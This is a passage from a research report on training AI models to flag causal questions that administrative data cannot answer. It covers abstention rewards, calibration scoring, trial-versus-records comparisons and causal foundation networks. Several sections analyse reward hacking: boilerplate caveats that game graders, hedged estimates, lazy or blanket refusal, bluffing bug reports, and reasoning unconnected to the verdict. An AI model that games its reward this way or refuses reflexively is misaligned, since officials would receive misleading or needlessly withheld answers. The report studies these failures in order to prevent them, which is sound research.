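| Claude Opus 5, without this training | 0.686 | 0.87 |

The trained model overtook Claude Opus 5, but reinforcement learning undid much of what imitation had taught it about cases with no cause. In 51 of 100 attempts at such cases, it blamed something that had not happened. Only 20 of the 235 test cases were of this kind, so the decline lowered the overall score by only about two points, and that score still rose by 12. A trainer who watched only the overall score would have missed the decline. For an agency, this is the most worrying result in the study, although the size of the drop is uncertain with so few cases.

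Even cases where the answer is "nothing happened" do not train a model to recognise an unanswerable question, because "nothing happened" is a definite finding, like "the programme had no effect". Before a case enters the dataset, a program checks that the model could work out the answer from the data, so TRACE excludes the unanswerable cases that a model should learn to flag.

| Study | Training material | What the training teaches |
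|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Complete graphs with all probabilities | Answering only |
| Chen and colleagues | Short problems with every relevant factor stated | Answering only |
| Astorga and colleagues | Causal systems written as code | Answering only |
| Wang and colleagues | Paired yes-or-no questions | Answering only |
| Sun and colleagues | Databases with a hidden change | Answering, including "no cause" |
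| *Abstain-R1* | Paired mathematics problems | Answering, abstaining and explaining why |

### LaLonde's comparison

Real records can serve as training cases if a trial has measured the same effect. The best-known example is the National Supported Work programme of the 1970s, which gave Americans with very poor job prospects up to 12 months of work training. The evaluators assigned people to the programme at random. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde replaced the randomised control group with people from national surveys, one of them linked to Social Security records, and checked whether the usual statistical methods could recover the trial's answer.

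The survey comparisons mostly failed to reproduce the trial's result. Imbens and Xu (2024) recount in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* that the trial estimated a gain in yearly earnings of about $886 for men and $851 for women, while many of the survey comparisons estimated large losses. The groups were already very different. The men in the trial had earned about $3,000 in 1975, compared with $14,000 and $19,000 for those in the two surveys.

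In 1999 Dehejia and Wahba got better results using only the men whose 1974 earnings were also on record. The trial's estimate for this subset was $1,794, and methods that compared participants only with similar people came close to it. The subset became a standard test for new methods.

Imbens and Xu reanalysed it with ten modern methods. In the survey linked to Social Security records, the raw difference was a loss of $8,497, but every adjusted estimate was a gain, and several were near $1,794. They also ran a negative control on earnings in 1975, before the programme started. The trial data correctly gave an effect of roughly zero, but every method gave a large loss on the survey data. This removes the main reason to trust the survey estimates of the programme's effect. It does not prove them wrong, because they adjust for 1975 earnings, which the negative control cannot do.

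Other parts of the data support the pessimistic reading. With the second survey, the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420. After Imbens and Xu restricted the data to comparable people, the trial's estimate was $306. The survey-based estimates were all negative, but too imprecise to rule out agreement with the trial. In LaLonde's original sample of men, modern methods again failed to recover the trial's result. Imbens and Xu suggest that the famous match may have given researchers "a false sense of confidence".

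Rewarding a model for coming close to $1,794 would teach it the same false confidence, because the trial shows the true effect but not whether the survey data support an estimate of it. The data can still make a good pair of training cases. When the model is given the participants and the randomised control group, it should estimate a gain of about $1,800. When it is given the same participants and the survey group, it should report the adjusted figure as valid only if the groups had no other important differences, and flag the failed negative control.

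These data are also well known, and *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026), which tests an AI agent on them, warns that a model may recite $1,794 from memory. A trainer could rename the columns and multiply all earnings by 1.7. The correct estimate would then be about $3,050, and an answer of $1,794 would show that the model had recited the old one.

### Insurance claims and drug trials

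Medicine offers many more pairs. In target trial emulation, researchers write down the trial they would like to run, then find the patients in existing records who would have qualified and compare those who received each treatment. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials and Their Non-Randomized* describes how the RCT-DUPLICATE project did this for 32 drug trials using three US insurance-claims databases, which are also administrative data.

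The project defined four measures of agreement, which *Cardiovascular outcomes of semaglutide and tirzepatide for patients with type 2 diabetes* sets out:

- Directional agreement: both estimates are on the same side of zero effect.
- Statistical agreement: both estimates and their whole 95% intervals are on the same side.
- Estimate agreement: the estimate from records falls inside the trial's 95% interval.
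- Standardised difference agreement: the gap between the two estimates, divided by √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²), is less than 1.96 in size, where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard errors.

All four measures are easy to satisfy. Suppose a small trial finds that a programme raises employment by 20 points, with a standard error of 10, and a large set of records gives an estimate of 2 points, with a standard error of 1. Both intervals lie just above zero, the records' estimate falls inside the trial's interval of 0.4 to 39.6, and the standardised difference is 18/√101, or 1.8. The two estimates agree on every measure, although one is ten times the other.

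Published rates of agreement between target trial emulations and randomised trials are fairly high. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, a systematic review, found standardised difference agreement in 79% of comparisons and estimate agreement in 69%. It cites an earlier review in which 68% of comparisons had effects of similar direction and size, and a study of covid-19 treatments that found 78% agreement. Agreement was lower in cancer research. *Target trial emulation in oncology* found that only 9 of 21 emulations (43%) met the standards for both statistical and estimate agreement. Those nine had reproduced a median of 80% of the trial's entry criteria, compared with 52% for the others. This suggests that a model should check how many of the criteria the records contain before it gives an estimate.

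An agency can't treat 79% as the chance that its own estimate is right. RCT-DUPLICATE chose trials whose treatments, outcomes and entry criteria researchers could measure in claims data, which excluded the hardest questions. Researchers who emulate a published trial may also know the result they are trying to reproduce. The systematic review cites a study of routine health data that included only analyses published before the corresponding trials. Those analyses markedly overestimated the benefits of treatment, and their estimates for deaths differed from the trials' by a factor of 1.31. The study made only 16 comparisons, but the analysts, like an official asking about a new programme, had no trial result to check against.

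Reviews of similar comparisons in education, job training and other social programmes also give mixed results. Estimates from records tend to come closer to trial results when the records include an earlier measurement of the outcome and the comparison group comes from the same area. These tendencies are good reasons to ask for such data, but they don't guarantee that a method will work in a particular case. A method that works for a job office where advisers followed a written rule can fail for one where they followed their instincts, even if both offices' records have the same columns. The method may also have seemed to work for the first office only because two biases cancelled out.

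Paired records are therefore more useful for testing a trained model than for teaching it when to flag. They can show whether its estimates and intervals are accurate on real data. Trials still in progress are especially useful because no model can have memorised their results. The semaglutide study compared its claims-based estimates with one such trial's results when they came out.

### Simulated agencies and real ones

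A simulator fitted to an agency's own files can still get the difference between treatments wrong. *Generative Synthetic Data for Causal Inference* (2026) explains that a generator that learns to reproduce records is trained only to match what happened to each person under the treatment they received. Even a perfect copy of the job office's table would fit worlds A, B and C equally well, so the designer still has to choose the causal structure.

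Simulated manuals are also more reliable than real ones. In the home-visiting case, if the manual describes a lottery, the department did draw lots. Real documents can be out of date or deliberately misleading, like the Robodebt proposal that went to Cabinet without mentioning averaging. Designers could add a reverse twin, in which the manual stays the same and the table changes. If the manual describes a lottery but nearly all the families who won a place live near the department's office, the model should point out the contradiction and ask what happened.

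A model may also learn to catch the threats its designer uses most and miss the others. In CauSim, the gains from training shrank when the content changed. Training on systems with nonsense names raised accuracy by 24 points on new systems of the same kind, from 15% to 39%, but by only 13 points on medical ones. To measure this problem, a trainer could leave one kind of threat, such as redefined fields, out of the training cases and test whether the model still catches it.

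The last test should use an agency's real files, and the staff who gave out the programme's places should write the answer key. They may not know the programme's true effect, but they can say whether they used a lottery, which families they favoured and when the data fields changed. That is enough to judge whether a flag is correct, and an agency could write such keys for dozens of past programmes without running new trials.

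## Rewards that make a justified flag worthwhile

A simulated case comes with an answer key, but the trainer still has to decide how many points to give each kind of reply. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more common, so a model will learn to flag only if a justified flag scores higher than a guess, which never happens under the most common scoring rule.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so it should always guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for admitting uncertainty. On those nine, a model that guesses when unsure will outrank an otherwise identical model that says "I don't know".

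The remedy is to make errors cost something. If a right answer earns 1, an error costs *k* and abstaining earns 0, a model with probability *p* of being right expects

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

from answering. This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With *k* = 3 the threshold is 75%. A model with a 70% chance of being right would lose 0.2 points on average by answering, and one with an 80% chance would gain 0.2. With *k* = 9 the threshold rises to 90%.

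Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the threshold in the question itself, because the right amount of caution depends on how the answer will be used. An official deciding which of two leaflets to print can accept a less certain answer than one deciding whether to close a programme. If the threshold isn't stated, the model must apply the same caution to both.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of reward in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. They trained three models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and tested them on two sets of general-knowledge questions under a rule that penalised errors. The models trained with a penalty for errors did better than those trained without one in all six comparisons, but in five of the six they still scored slightly below the zero that a model would earn by never answering. The penalty removed the incentive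 to guess but did not teach the models which of their answers to trust.

### Reasoning training and abstention

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. Developers train them largely on mathematics and code, where every problem has a checkable answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this training affects abstention, using more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some are mathematics problems from which the researchers deleted facts needed for a solution.

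One study compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. When they should have abstained, the reasoning models did so 24% less often on average. Letting one of them reason at greater length made its answers more accurate but did not improve its abstention, and on one dataset made it worse. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing fact.

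Two pairs of models are a small sample, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The best evidence on that effect comes from Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. The models abstained less after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. On questions with missing context, which most resemble the job office's table, abstention had already dropped sharply when the models learned to imitate example answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that few of those examples had missing context.

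*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) again found that reasoning models, this time from six families, were worse than their ordinary versions at abstaining relative to answering. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that rewarding only outcomes selects against declining on every kind of question, because a model never gains by declining. But the damage is avoidable, since GPT-6 Astra abstained almost perfectly on CausalDS.

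Part of the problem also seems to be that models don't report what they have already worked out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution but don't state this in their answers. If the same is true of causal questions, changing the reward may achieve more than teaching models more about confounding.

### Scoring stated confidence

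A trainer can have the model report its confidence instead of forcing it to choose between answering and abstaining. A model is calibrated if its reported confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70 of every 100 answers given with 70% confidence are correct.

To teach this, the trainer needs a proper scoring rule, meaning one under which a model gets its best expected score by stating its real confidence. The Brier score is a common example. It is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right:

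| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The model's expected penalty is lowest when it states its actual confidence. This requires squaring the gap. If the penalty were the gap itself, a model that was 70% confident would expect a penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%, so it would learn to exaggerate.

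Calibration alone does not make a model useful. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence in every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but an official can't use its confidence to separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Another model states 90% confidence in half its answers and 30% in the rest, and is right at those rates. It is also right 60% of the time overall, but its average Brier score is better (0.15 compared with 0.24) because the score also rewards telling right answers from wrong ones.

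A proper scoring rule for 95% intervals sets the penalty at the interval's width plus 40 times the distance by which it misses the truth. If a job programme's true effect is 28 points, an interval from 16 to 24 has a penalty of 8 + 40 × 4 = 168, while one from 9 to 31 has a penalty of 22. An interval from −100 to 100 never misses but has a penalty of 200. A trainer could use this rule to correct the narrow intervals that models gave on CausalDS.

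Rewarding a model only for the accuracy of its stated confidence can teach it to abstain. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Training with the Brier score raised its abstention rate from 3% to 99%, and a logarithmic score had the same effect. This is probably because a model that replies "I don't know" and states 0% confidence that this is the right answer receives no penalty. With one variant of the logarithmic score, abstention was below 1% after training.

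Adding a point for each right answer removes this escape but encourages guessing. A model that has probability *p* of being right, and reports that probability, has an expected score of *p*², which is *p* points for the answer minus an expected Brier penalty of *p*(1 − *p*). This score is never negative, so the model gains by answering everything, including questions on which it has a 10% chance of being right. It will label those guesses as 10% likely, but the label helps only if the official reads it.

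### Confidence about effects that nobody observes

Checking a model's calibration requires eventually finding out which of its statements were right. Suppose a model makes 1,000 statements about an agency's records, each with 80% confidence. Of these, 900 are counts and forecasts that staff can check, and 720 of them (80%) turn out to be right. The other 100 are about the effects of programmes that claimants chose to join, as in world B. All 100 could be wrong, but no later record would show it, so the model would look perfectly calibrated to the agency.

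The model may also be confident for the wrong reason. In world B it can compute the 20-point gap correctly every time, so methods that score an answer by whether repeated attempts agree would give that figure the highest score.

The true effect is known in simulated cases, but where it is not identifiable, a model scored against it would learn only how often the simulation's designer made programmes succeed. The trainer should instead score the model's confidence that the records and documents determine the effect. The identification algorithm labels that statement true or false, so the trainer can use a proper scoring rule. The model's confidence in the size of the effect should count towards the score only when the label is "true".

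### Rewards for right, wrong and abstaining

Most research on abstention uses a three-way reward. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and abstaining earns an amount *a* that the trainer chooses. The model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds (1 + *a*)/2.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on about 8,000 questions each, varying *a*. The results below are for multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams.

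| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite, 2 billion parameters: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen, 4 billion parameters: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0% | 61 / 39 / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7% | 60 / 33 / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78% | 56 / 27 / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100% | 48 / 10 / 41% |

At the highest setting, 82% of Qwen's answers were right, up from about 70% before training, but it answered far fewer questions. Granite stopped answering. Under this reward, that was sensible if Granite had no way to separate the questions it would get right from the rest. Before training, it was right on about 47% of questions, so answering all of them would have earned an average of −0.06 points per question, compared with 0.3 for abstaining. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little.

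On harder mathematics problems with open answers, Granite had the opposite difficulty. It almost never abstained before training, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward, and the model never learned to abstain. Jha and colleagues addressed this by first training it to imitate examples, some of which had "I don't know" as the answer. The model then abstained on 39% of problems and gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones.

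Abstaining is wiser on hard questions than on easy ones, so *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) varies the reward for abstaining by question instead of keeping it fixed. The training method samples eight replies to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It also calculates *p̂*, the share of right answers among the replies that attempted one, and adds 1 − 2*p̂* to the credit for abstaining. This adds 0.67 if one of six attempts is right and subtracts 0.67 if five of six are.

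Two 8-billion-parameter models were trained on 656 factual questions and tested on AbstentionBench. They were scored by F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions a model abstained on with the share of its abstentions that were warranted. TIAR beat the fixed three-way reward on 17 of 31 sets of questions, with a single training run per model. According to the abstract, TIAR scores best in five of six categories, but in the detailed results it leads outright in one category for one model and two for the other.

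The choice of base model mattered much more than the training method. On mathematics problems with missing information, the Llama model trained with TIAR abstained in 64% of the cases where it should have, compared with 98% for the Qwen model. Each model's figure was similar under the other training methods. An agency might therefore gain more by choosing a different model than by refining the reward.

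All these training questions had answers, so the models learned to abstain when they were likely to make a mistake, rather than when a question was unanswerable.

### Training a separate selector

Terven and colleagues compared training the answering model itself against training a second component to decide which answers to release. Their main experiment used Qwen3-14B and general-knowledge questions. The reward was equivalent to the one with *k*, scaled to the threshold stated in each question.

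For the selector, the original model wrote four answers to each of 2,000 questions. A copy of the model learned to predict, from the question and the answer, whether the answer was right. At test time the system showed an answer only if its predicted chance of being right exceeded the threshold. The selector was compared with a simpler filter, in which the untrained model was asked whether its answer was true and its confidence was adjusted to correct for overconfidence.

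The selector released answers to 31% of questions, compared with 20% for the filter, and the share of released answers that were wrong fell from 23% to 14.5%. Twelve reinforcement-learning runs tested three changes to the training recipe, and none gave a consistent gain. Those runs took about 24 hours of computing, compared with two hours for training the selectors.

Part of the difficulty is that this kind of reinforcement learning compares replies to the same question. If all eight replies attempt an answer, raising the threshold lowers every score by the same amount and leaves the comparison unchanged, so the model gets no signal to be more cautious. The penalty can teach the model to abstain more often only if it already abstains sometimes. Granite's failure on open mathematics problems fits this explanation.

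On a second set of questions, the selector still beat the filter on average but scored below a system that never answers. A selector trained on one agency's files might fail on another's in the same way. Training it to spot factual errors would also not teach it to reject a correctly calculated gap, so for causal questions its training examples would have to mark such estimates as unsupported.

### Paying for the missing information

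The reward in *Abstain-R1* comes closest to what an official needs, because the model earns most of the credit for explaining its refusal. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earns 0.3, and correctly naming what is missing earns another 0.7. A small language model compares the explanation with a reference answer. On an answerable question, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and a needless "I don't know" loses 1. The model also earns a point on every question for following the required format.

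The researchers first had a 3-billion-parameter model imitate 4,600 examples, then applied reinforcement learning to a mixture in which about 30% of the questions were unanswerable. They also trained versions with one ingredient removed:

| Version | Right on answerable questions | Needless "I don't know" | Abstained when it should | Also named what was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 19% | 9% | 1% |
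| Full training | 57% | 20% | 68% | 55% |
| No penalty for needless abstention | 46% | 36% | 82% | 64% |
| No imitation stage | 53% | 13% | 65% | 9% |
| No reward for naming what is missing | 56% | 17% | 65% | 50% |
| No unanswerable questions | 68% | 1% | 4% | 3% |

Full training greatly improved the model's handling of unanswerable questions, and the penalty for needless abstention clearly mattered. The reward for naming the missing information added only about five percentage points, much less than the imitation stage added. Without the imitation stage, the model learned to collect the 0.3 for abstaining and almost never earned the other 0.7. A trainer who wants specific flags should therefore start with well-written examples.

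Including unanswerable questions in training lowered accuracy on answerable ones, a cost that is not visible in the comparison with the untrained model. As the last row shows, the same training without unanswerable questions produced a model that was right on 68% of answerable ones, 10 points more than the full version. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reported a more hopeful result, finding that training on questions with missing premises did not reduce two models' ability to solve hard mathematics problems. However, it counted a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded, so a model could refuse half the time and still do well.

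Prompting is also a serious alternative to training. An untrained 32-billion-parameter model given five worked examples in its prompt abstained on 66% of unanswerable questions and named the missing information on 60%, slightly more than the trained model. An agency should try prompting before paying for training.

### A reward for causal questions

A reward for administrative data can combine these ideas. Suppose each simulated case comes with a label from the identification algorithm, the threats present in the case and the documents an analyst would have. The model fills in its verdict, the main threat and the information it needs, then writes its reply to the official. It earns:

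| Case | Reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The records can answer | Estimate with an interval | 0 to 1, depending on the interval's penalty |
| The records can answer | Flag | −1 |
| The records cannot answer | Estimate presented as the effect | −3 |
| The records cannot answer | Flag | 0.2 + 0.4*T* + 0.4*M* − 0.2*F* |

*T* is 1 if the model names the threat that prevents an answer, and *M* is 1 if the information it requests would make one possible. *F* is the number of named threats that the documents rule out. A conditional answer or a range counts as a flag if the model states the assumption behind it. A correct estimate still counts as an estimate if the model notes its scope, for example that it covers only the families the department investigated.

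The penalties determine when the model should flag. Let *u* be the probability that the records can't support a causal answer, and suppose either reply earns full marks when it is right. An estimate then earns (1 − *u*) − 3*u* on average, and a flag earns *u* − (1 − *u*), so the flag is better when *u* exceeds one third. If the penalty for an unsupported estimate were 1 instead of 3, the threshold would be one half. These weights are a starting point, and an agency should set them according to how much harm each kind of error would do.

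The program can check *M* by adding the requested column or fact to the causal graph and running the identification algorithm again, so it doesn't need to compare the model's wording with a reference answer. If the effect is now identifiable, the request was good, even if the designer had a different one in mind. For the job programme, the checking program could accept a request for either motivation or the certificate.

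### Stock caveats

A model could try to exploit this reward by attaching the same paragraph to every reply: "These results may reflect confounding, selection bias or measurement error. More information on how people were chosen would be needed." If the grader only searched for the name of the right threat and any request for information, this paragraph would earn the full 1 point in every unanswerable case. If 80% of the training cases were unanswerable, a model that always used it would average 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 without reading any files.

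Pairing each unanswerable case with an answerable twin makes half the cases answerable, which lowers the paragraph's average reward to zero. The deductions for irrelevant threats lower it further. If only one of the three threats is present and the request is too vague to help, the paragraph earns 0.2 + 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2 in an unanswerable case and −1 in an answerable one, an average of −0.4. A model that tells the twins apart and names the right threat can approach an average of 1.

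A model might also hedge by giving the 20-point estimate with the caveat to earn credit for both. If a reply presents the number as the programme's effect, the grader should treat it as an estimate, whatever verdict the model entered. This rule is especially important because models tend to name a flaw and then endorse the claim anyway.

A model may flag needlessly because flagging takes less work than answering. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, calls this "lazy refusal". Its reward for refusing rises with the difficulty of the question and falls if the model starts to refuse too often. The equivalent for administrative data would be asking how the office assigned places when the manual already explains it. The trainer can treat such a request as a needless flag.

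Some stock caveats will get past any grader, so the trainer should also test for them directly. One test is to grade each flag against the answer key for a different case, where a specific flag should lose most of its marks but a stock caveat will score about the same. Another is to replace the manual paragraph that created the problem and ask the model again. If the model was using that paragraph, it should withdraw the flag.

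The grader also needs testing. *Abstain-R1* used a strict grader in training to make vague explanations less likely to earn credit, and a different, stronger model for the final evaluation. Changing graders is a sensible precaution because a model trained against one grader may learn that grader's weaknesses.

### When the trainer can check only one verdict

With real files, the trainer may be able to confirm that a flag is justified, for example when staff verify that keen claimants volunteered, but nobody can prove that a file contains no hidden problem. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied the same imbalance in computer code. If a model calls a program buggy and gives an input on which it fails, a test can confirm the bug, but no test can prove that a program is correct.

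Suppose the model gets a reward of *b* for answering "correct", which the trainer can't check, and *r* for reporting a bug that the test confirms. If its bug reports succeed with probability *p*, reporting a bug in a faulty program has a higher expected reward only when *p* × *r* is greater than *b*. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule on two code models, logic puzzles and school mathematics. When *p* × *r* exceeded *b* at the start of training, no run ended with the model bluffing on nearly everything. Most runs that started well below that threshold did end that way, but some that started just below it recovered because the model's success rate rose during training.

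A much larger reward for bugs did not solve the problem. When *pr* was three times *b*, the two code models recognised only about half of the correct programs as correct, because they had also begun to report bugs in programs that had none.

Under this rule, if a model reviewing an agency's files earns 1 point for reporting no problem, and staff confirm half of the threats it names, a confirmed flag must earn more than 2 points. At 6 points, the results for code suggest that the model would start flagging sound lotteries. Simulated cases avoid this dilemma because the trainer can check both verdicts, which is a good reason to do most of the training on them. For trainers who do use real files, Bottman and Oblomkov found that it helps to start with a large reward for the checkable verdict and cut it once the model earns it reliably.

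### Whether better answers mean better reasoning

A model can also learn the right verdict for the wrong reason. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewarding final answers improves the reasoning that precedes them. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle. To see whether the model used its reasoning, they cut the reasoning off at different points and checked how much the answer changed. To see whether the reasoning was complete, they gave it to a second model and checked whether that model's answer was the same with and without the question.

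Accuracy generally rose, but the reasoning had less influence on the answer in 19 of the 40 tasks and became less complete in 17. Both measures improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. Where both were low after training, a model trained to answer without any reasoning did about as well, so the written reasoning probably contributed little to performance.

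Yu and colleagues found two remedies. The first was to have the model imitate a few worked solutions before reinforcement learning. With 64 examples, both measures rose substantially on eight tasks where they had been close to zero. The second was to add either measure to the reward, which improved the reasoning without reducing accuracy. The researchers suspected that a model might inflate both measures by copying the question into its reasoning, but the improvement remained after they deleted any restatement of the question.

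These were small models solving puzzles, and larger ones may behave differently, but the same thing could easily happen with flags. If simulated manuals with a lottery tend to be longer, a model rewarded only for its verdict might learn to flag the short ones and then write a plausible paragraph about confounding. Scoring the threat and the missing information it identifies makes this harder. The trainer can also cut the reasoning off before it reaches the part of the manual that describes how the office gave out places. If the verdict is already settled by then, the explanation that follows is not the reason for it.

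## Models that estimate effects directly from tables

A language model estimates an effect by reading the manual, choosing a method and writing code. A prior-data fitted network uses only the table and returns an estimate in one pass, often in under a second. Its developers train it once on simulated datasets, and an agency can then use it on its own records without further fitting. This would suit an agency with hundreds of programmes to evaluate. But a table does not show whether it can support a causal answer, so the network's assumptions about confounding have to come from the simulated datasets.

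### Training and use

Ma, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, describe how they train a network called CausalFM:

1. A program draws a simulated world at random, with a causal graph and equations.
2. It generates a table from that world, containing only the columns an analyst would see.
3. It picks a simulated person and computes their outcome with and without the intervention. The difference is the true effect.
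4. The network receives the table and the person's recorded characteristics, and spreads its probability over the possible effects.
5. Training adjusts the network to put more probability on the true effect, and the program draws a new world.

The "prior" in the name is the developers' choice of which worlds to simulate and how often. Training CausalFM took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. A similar network, *Do-PFN* (2025), learned from millions of simulated worlds.

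To use the finished network, the job office would enter its 2,000 files and the characteristics of one claimant. The network would return a distribution of likely effects for claimants of that kind, and averaging the effects over all claimants would give the programme's average effect.

### Assumptions hidden in the simulated worlds

As in the home-visiting example, a network given a table without a manual averages over the simulated worlds that could have produced it. For the job office's table, it would estimate an effect of 20 points if all those worlds used lotteries, but only 2 points if nine in ten were like world B.

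In a related result, Ma and colleagues prove that to guarantee a network converges on the right effect in world A, its developers must exclude from the training data every world that produces the same table with a different effect, including world B, unless the errors happen to cancel. A network trained this way has no training examples of hidden confounding and cannot report it. An analyst who draws a causal graph puts the assumption of no hidden confounding on paper, where the office's staff can dispute it, but here the assumption is in the simulator's code.

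The main designs handle this differently:

| Network | Simulated worlds | What the user must know |
|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | The table contains every confounder | That this is true of the agency's table |
| Do-PFN | Many structures, including some where the effect is not identifiable | How well the simulated mix matches the agency |
| CausalFM | Separate sets for recorded confounders, front-door problems and instruments | Which setting applies, and which column plays which part |

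In its worlds with instruments, CausalFM also assumes that a hidden cause such as motivation can change a person's chance of finding work, but not how much the programme helps them. Under that assumption, the 20-point effect among people who joined because of a letter applies to everyone with the same recorded characteristics. CausalDS counts that conclusion as a mistake because its stories do not include the assumption.

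In Ma and colleagues' tests on ten simulated datasets with recorded confounders, CausalFM's average error was 0.52, compared with 0.59 for Do-PFN and 0.56 for both CausalPFN and the best method fitted separately to each dataset. These differences are small relative to the variation in the results. CausalFM had a clearer advantage over Do-PFN on front-door problems (0.85 against 1.27), but a conventional front-door method had an error of 0.89.

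An outside comparison by Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026), *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, was less favourable. It tested all three networks on the same 40 simulated worlds, changing only which columns they were given. CausalFM had the lowest error when the table included an instrument. With recorded confounders, a front-door variable or two proxies, the lowest error came from combining TabPFN, a network trained for ordinary prediction, with an explicit causal method for each setting.

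Jung and colleagues also changed the simulated worlds to see whether the estimates responded correctly. When they reversed the direction of the confounding but left the effect alone, CausalPFN's estimates still changed. When they doubled the effect, Do-PFN's estimates did not change accordingly. On simulated earnings data modelled on LaLonde's comparison, CausalFM's typical error was roughly $9,000 with one survey and $21,000 with the other, against $3,300 and $6,600 for CausalPFN. All four errors exceed the $1,794 gain in the trial. This test also assumes that the table contains every confounder. When Jung and colleagues hid one in separate tests, most models' errors rose sharply.

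### TCPFN's warnings

In *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals*, Talupula and Sharma (2026) tried to build a network, TCPFN, that would warn its users. It analyses records that follow the same units over time, mainly factory sensor data. Along with an effect estimate, it gives a probability that the true effect is zero, a score from 0 to 1 for the strength of hidden confounding, and a probability that the effect is identifiable. It also classifies the causal structure and estimates how much of the effect passes through recorded variables.

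The simulator supplies the labels for all of these. Of the worlds in its main set, 25% have random treatment and no effect, 25% have a direct effect with confounding that the table can correct, and 15% have strong hidden confounding and no effect. In the rest, the effect passes through another variable, the confounding changes over time, or treatment and outcome affect each other. Training everything at once had made the effect estimates worse, so Talupula and Sharma trained the network only to estimate effects for the first 20,000 steps. They then added the outputs for zero effects and confounding, and added the remaining outputs after 50,000 steps.

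The paper reports tests of two of the outputs on 1,000 new datasets from the same simulator. TCPFN judged whether the effect was zero with 94% accuracy. It classified the causal structure correctly 68% of the time, which the paper compares with 25% for random guessing. But the classifier merges three kinds of world into one class called "confounded", which makes up half of the datasets, so always choosing that class would score about 50%. The merged class includes worlds with random treatment and no effect, so TCPFN could classify an agency's data from a proper lottery as confounded if the programme had no effect.

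The paper gives no test results for the confounding score or the identifiability probability, the two outputs closest to a flag. Talupula and Sharma call all these outputs "learned heuristics, not formal guarantees". They explain that the network has learned only which patterns went with the label "identifiable" in its simulator, so it would have to give worlds A and B the same warning. They also advise against using the outputs for high-stakes decisions without expert checks, or in place of formal sensitivity analysis.

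Both authors work at the company ProfitOps, and their largest demonstration uses a paper mill's confidential data, for which nobody has a list of the true causes. How TCPFN compares with an established method, PCMCI, also depends on the cut-off used. At a fixed cut-off, TCPFN scored 0.39 for finding the causal links in a chemical-plant benchmark, while PCMCI scored zero because it puts its scores on a different scale. With the best cut-off for each, PCMCI scored 1.00 and TCPFN 0.61. The paper reports both comparisons, but an agency that saw only the first would choose the wrong tool.

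### Training a network to return a range

The survey *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) describes a more recent approach, in which the network returns bounds on the effect when it is not identifiable. This requires the simulator to include all the worlds that could have produced the table.

Bellot and Dhir (2026), in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, show how to do this when every column has a limited number of values. In the job office's table there can be only eight kinds of claimant, because each one either joins or does not, and would either find work regardless, never find it, find it only with the programme, or find it only without. Worlds A, B and C are different mixtures of these kinds. The simulator draws mixtures at random and rules none out. With enough data, a large enough network should then give some probability to every answer the table allows and none to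 any other. For the share in work if everyone joined, the allowed answers are the range of 30% to 80% calculated earlier.

In tests on tables with two yes-or-no columns, the network's ranges achieved 99% coverage with 10 rows and 100% with 50 or more. Their average width, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.67 with 50 rows and 0.63 with 400, so the extra rows helped little. An older method reached the same width at 400 rows but took 1.5 seconds, compared with 0.025 for the network. Real files have many more columns, and the number of kinds of person grows very quickly with each added column.

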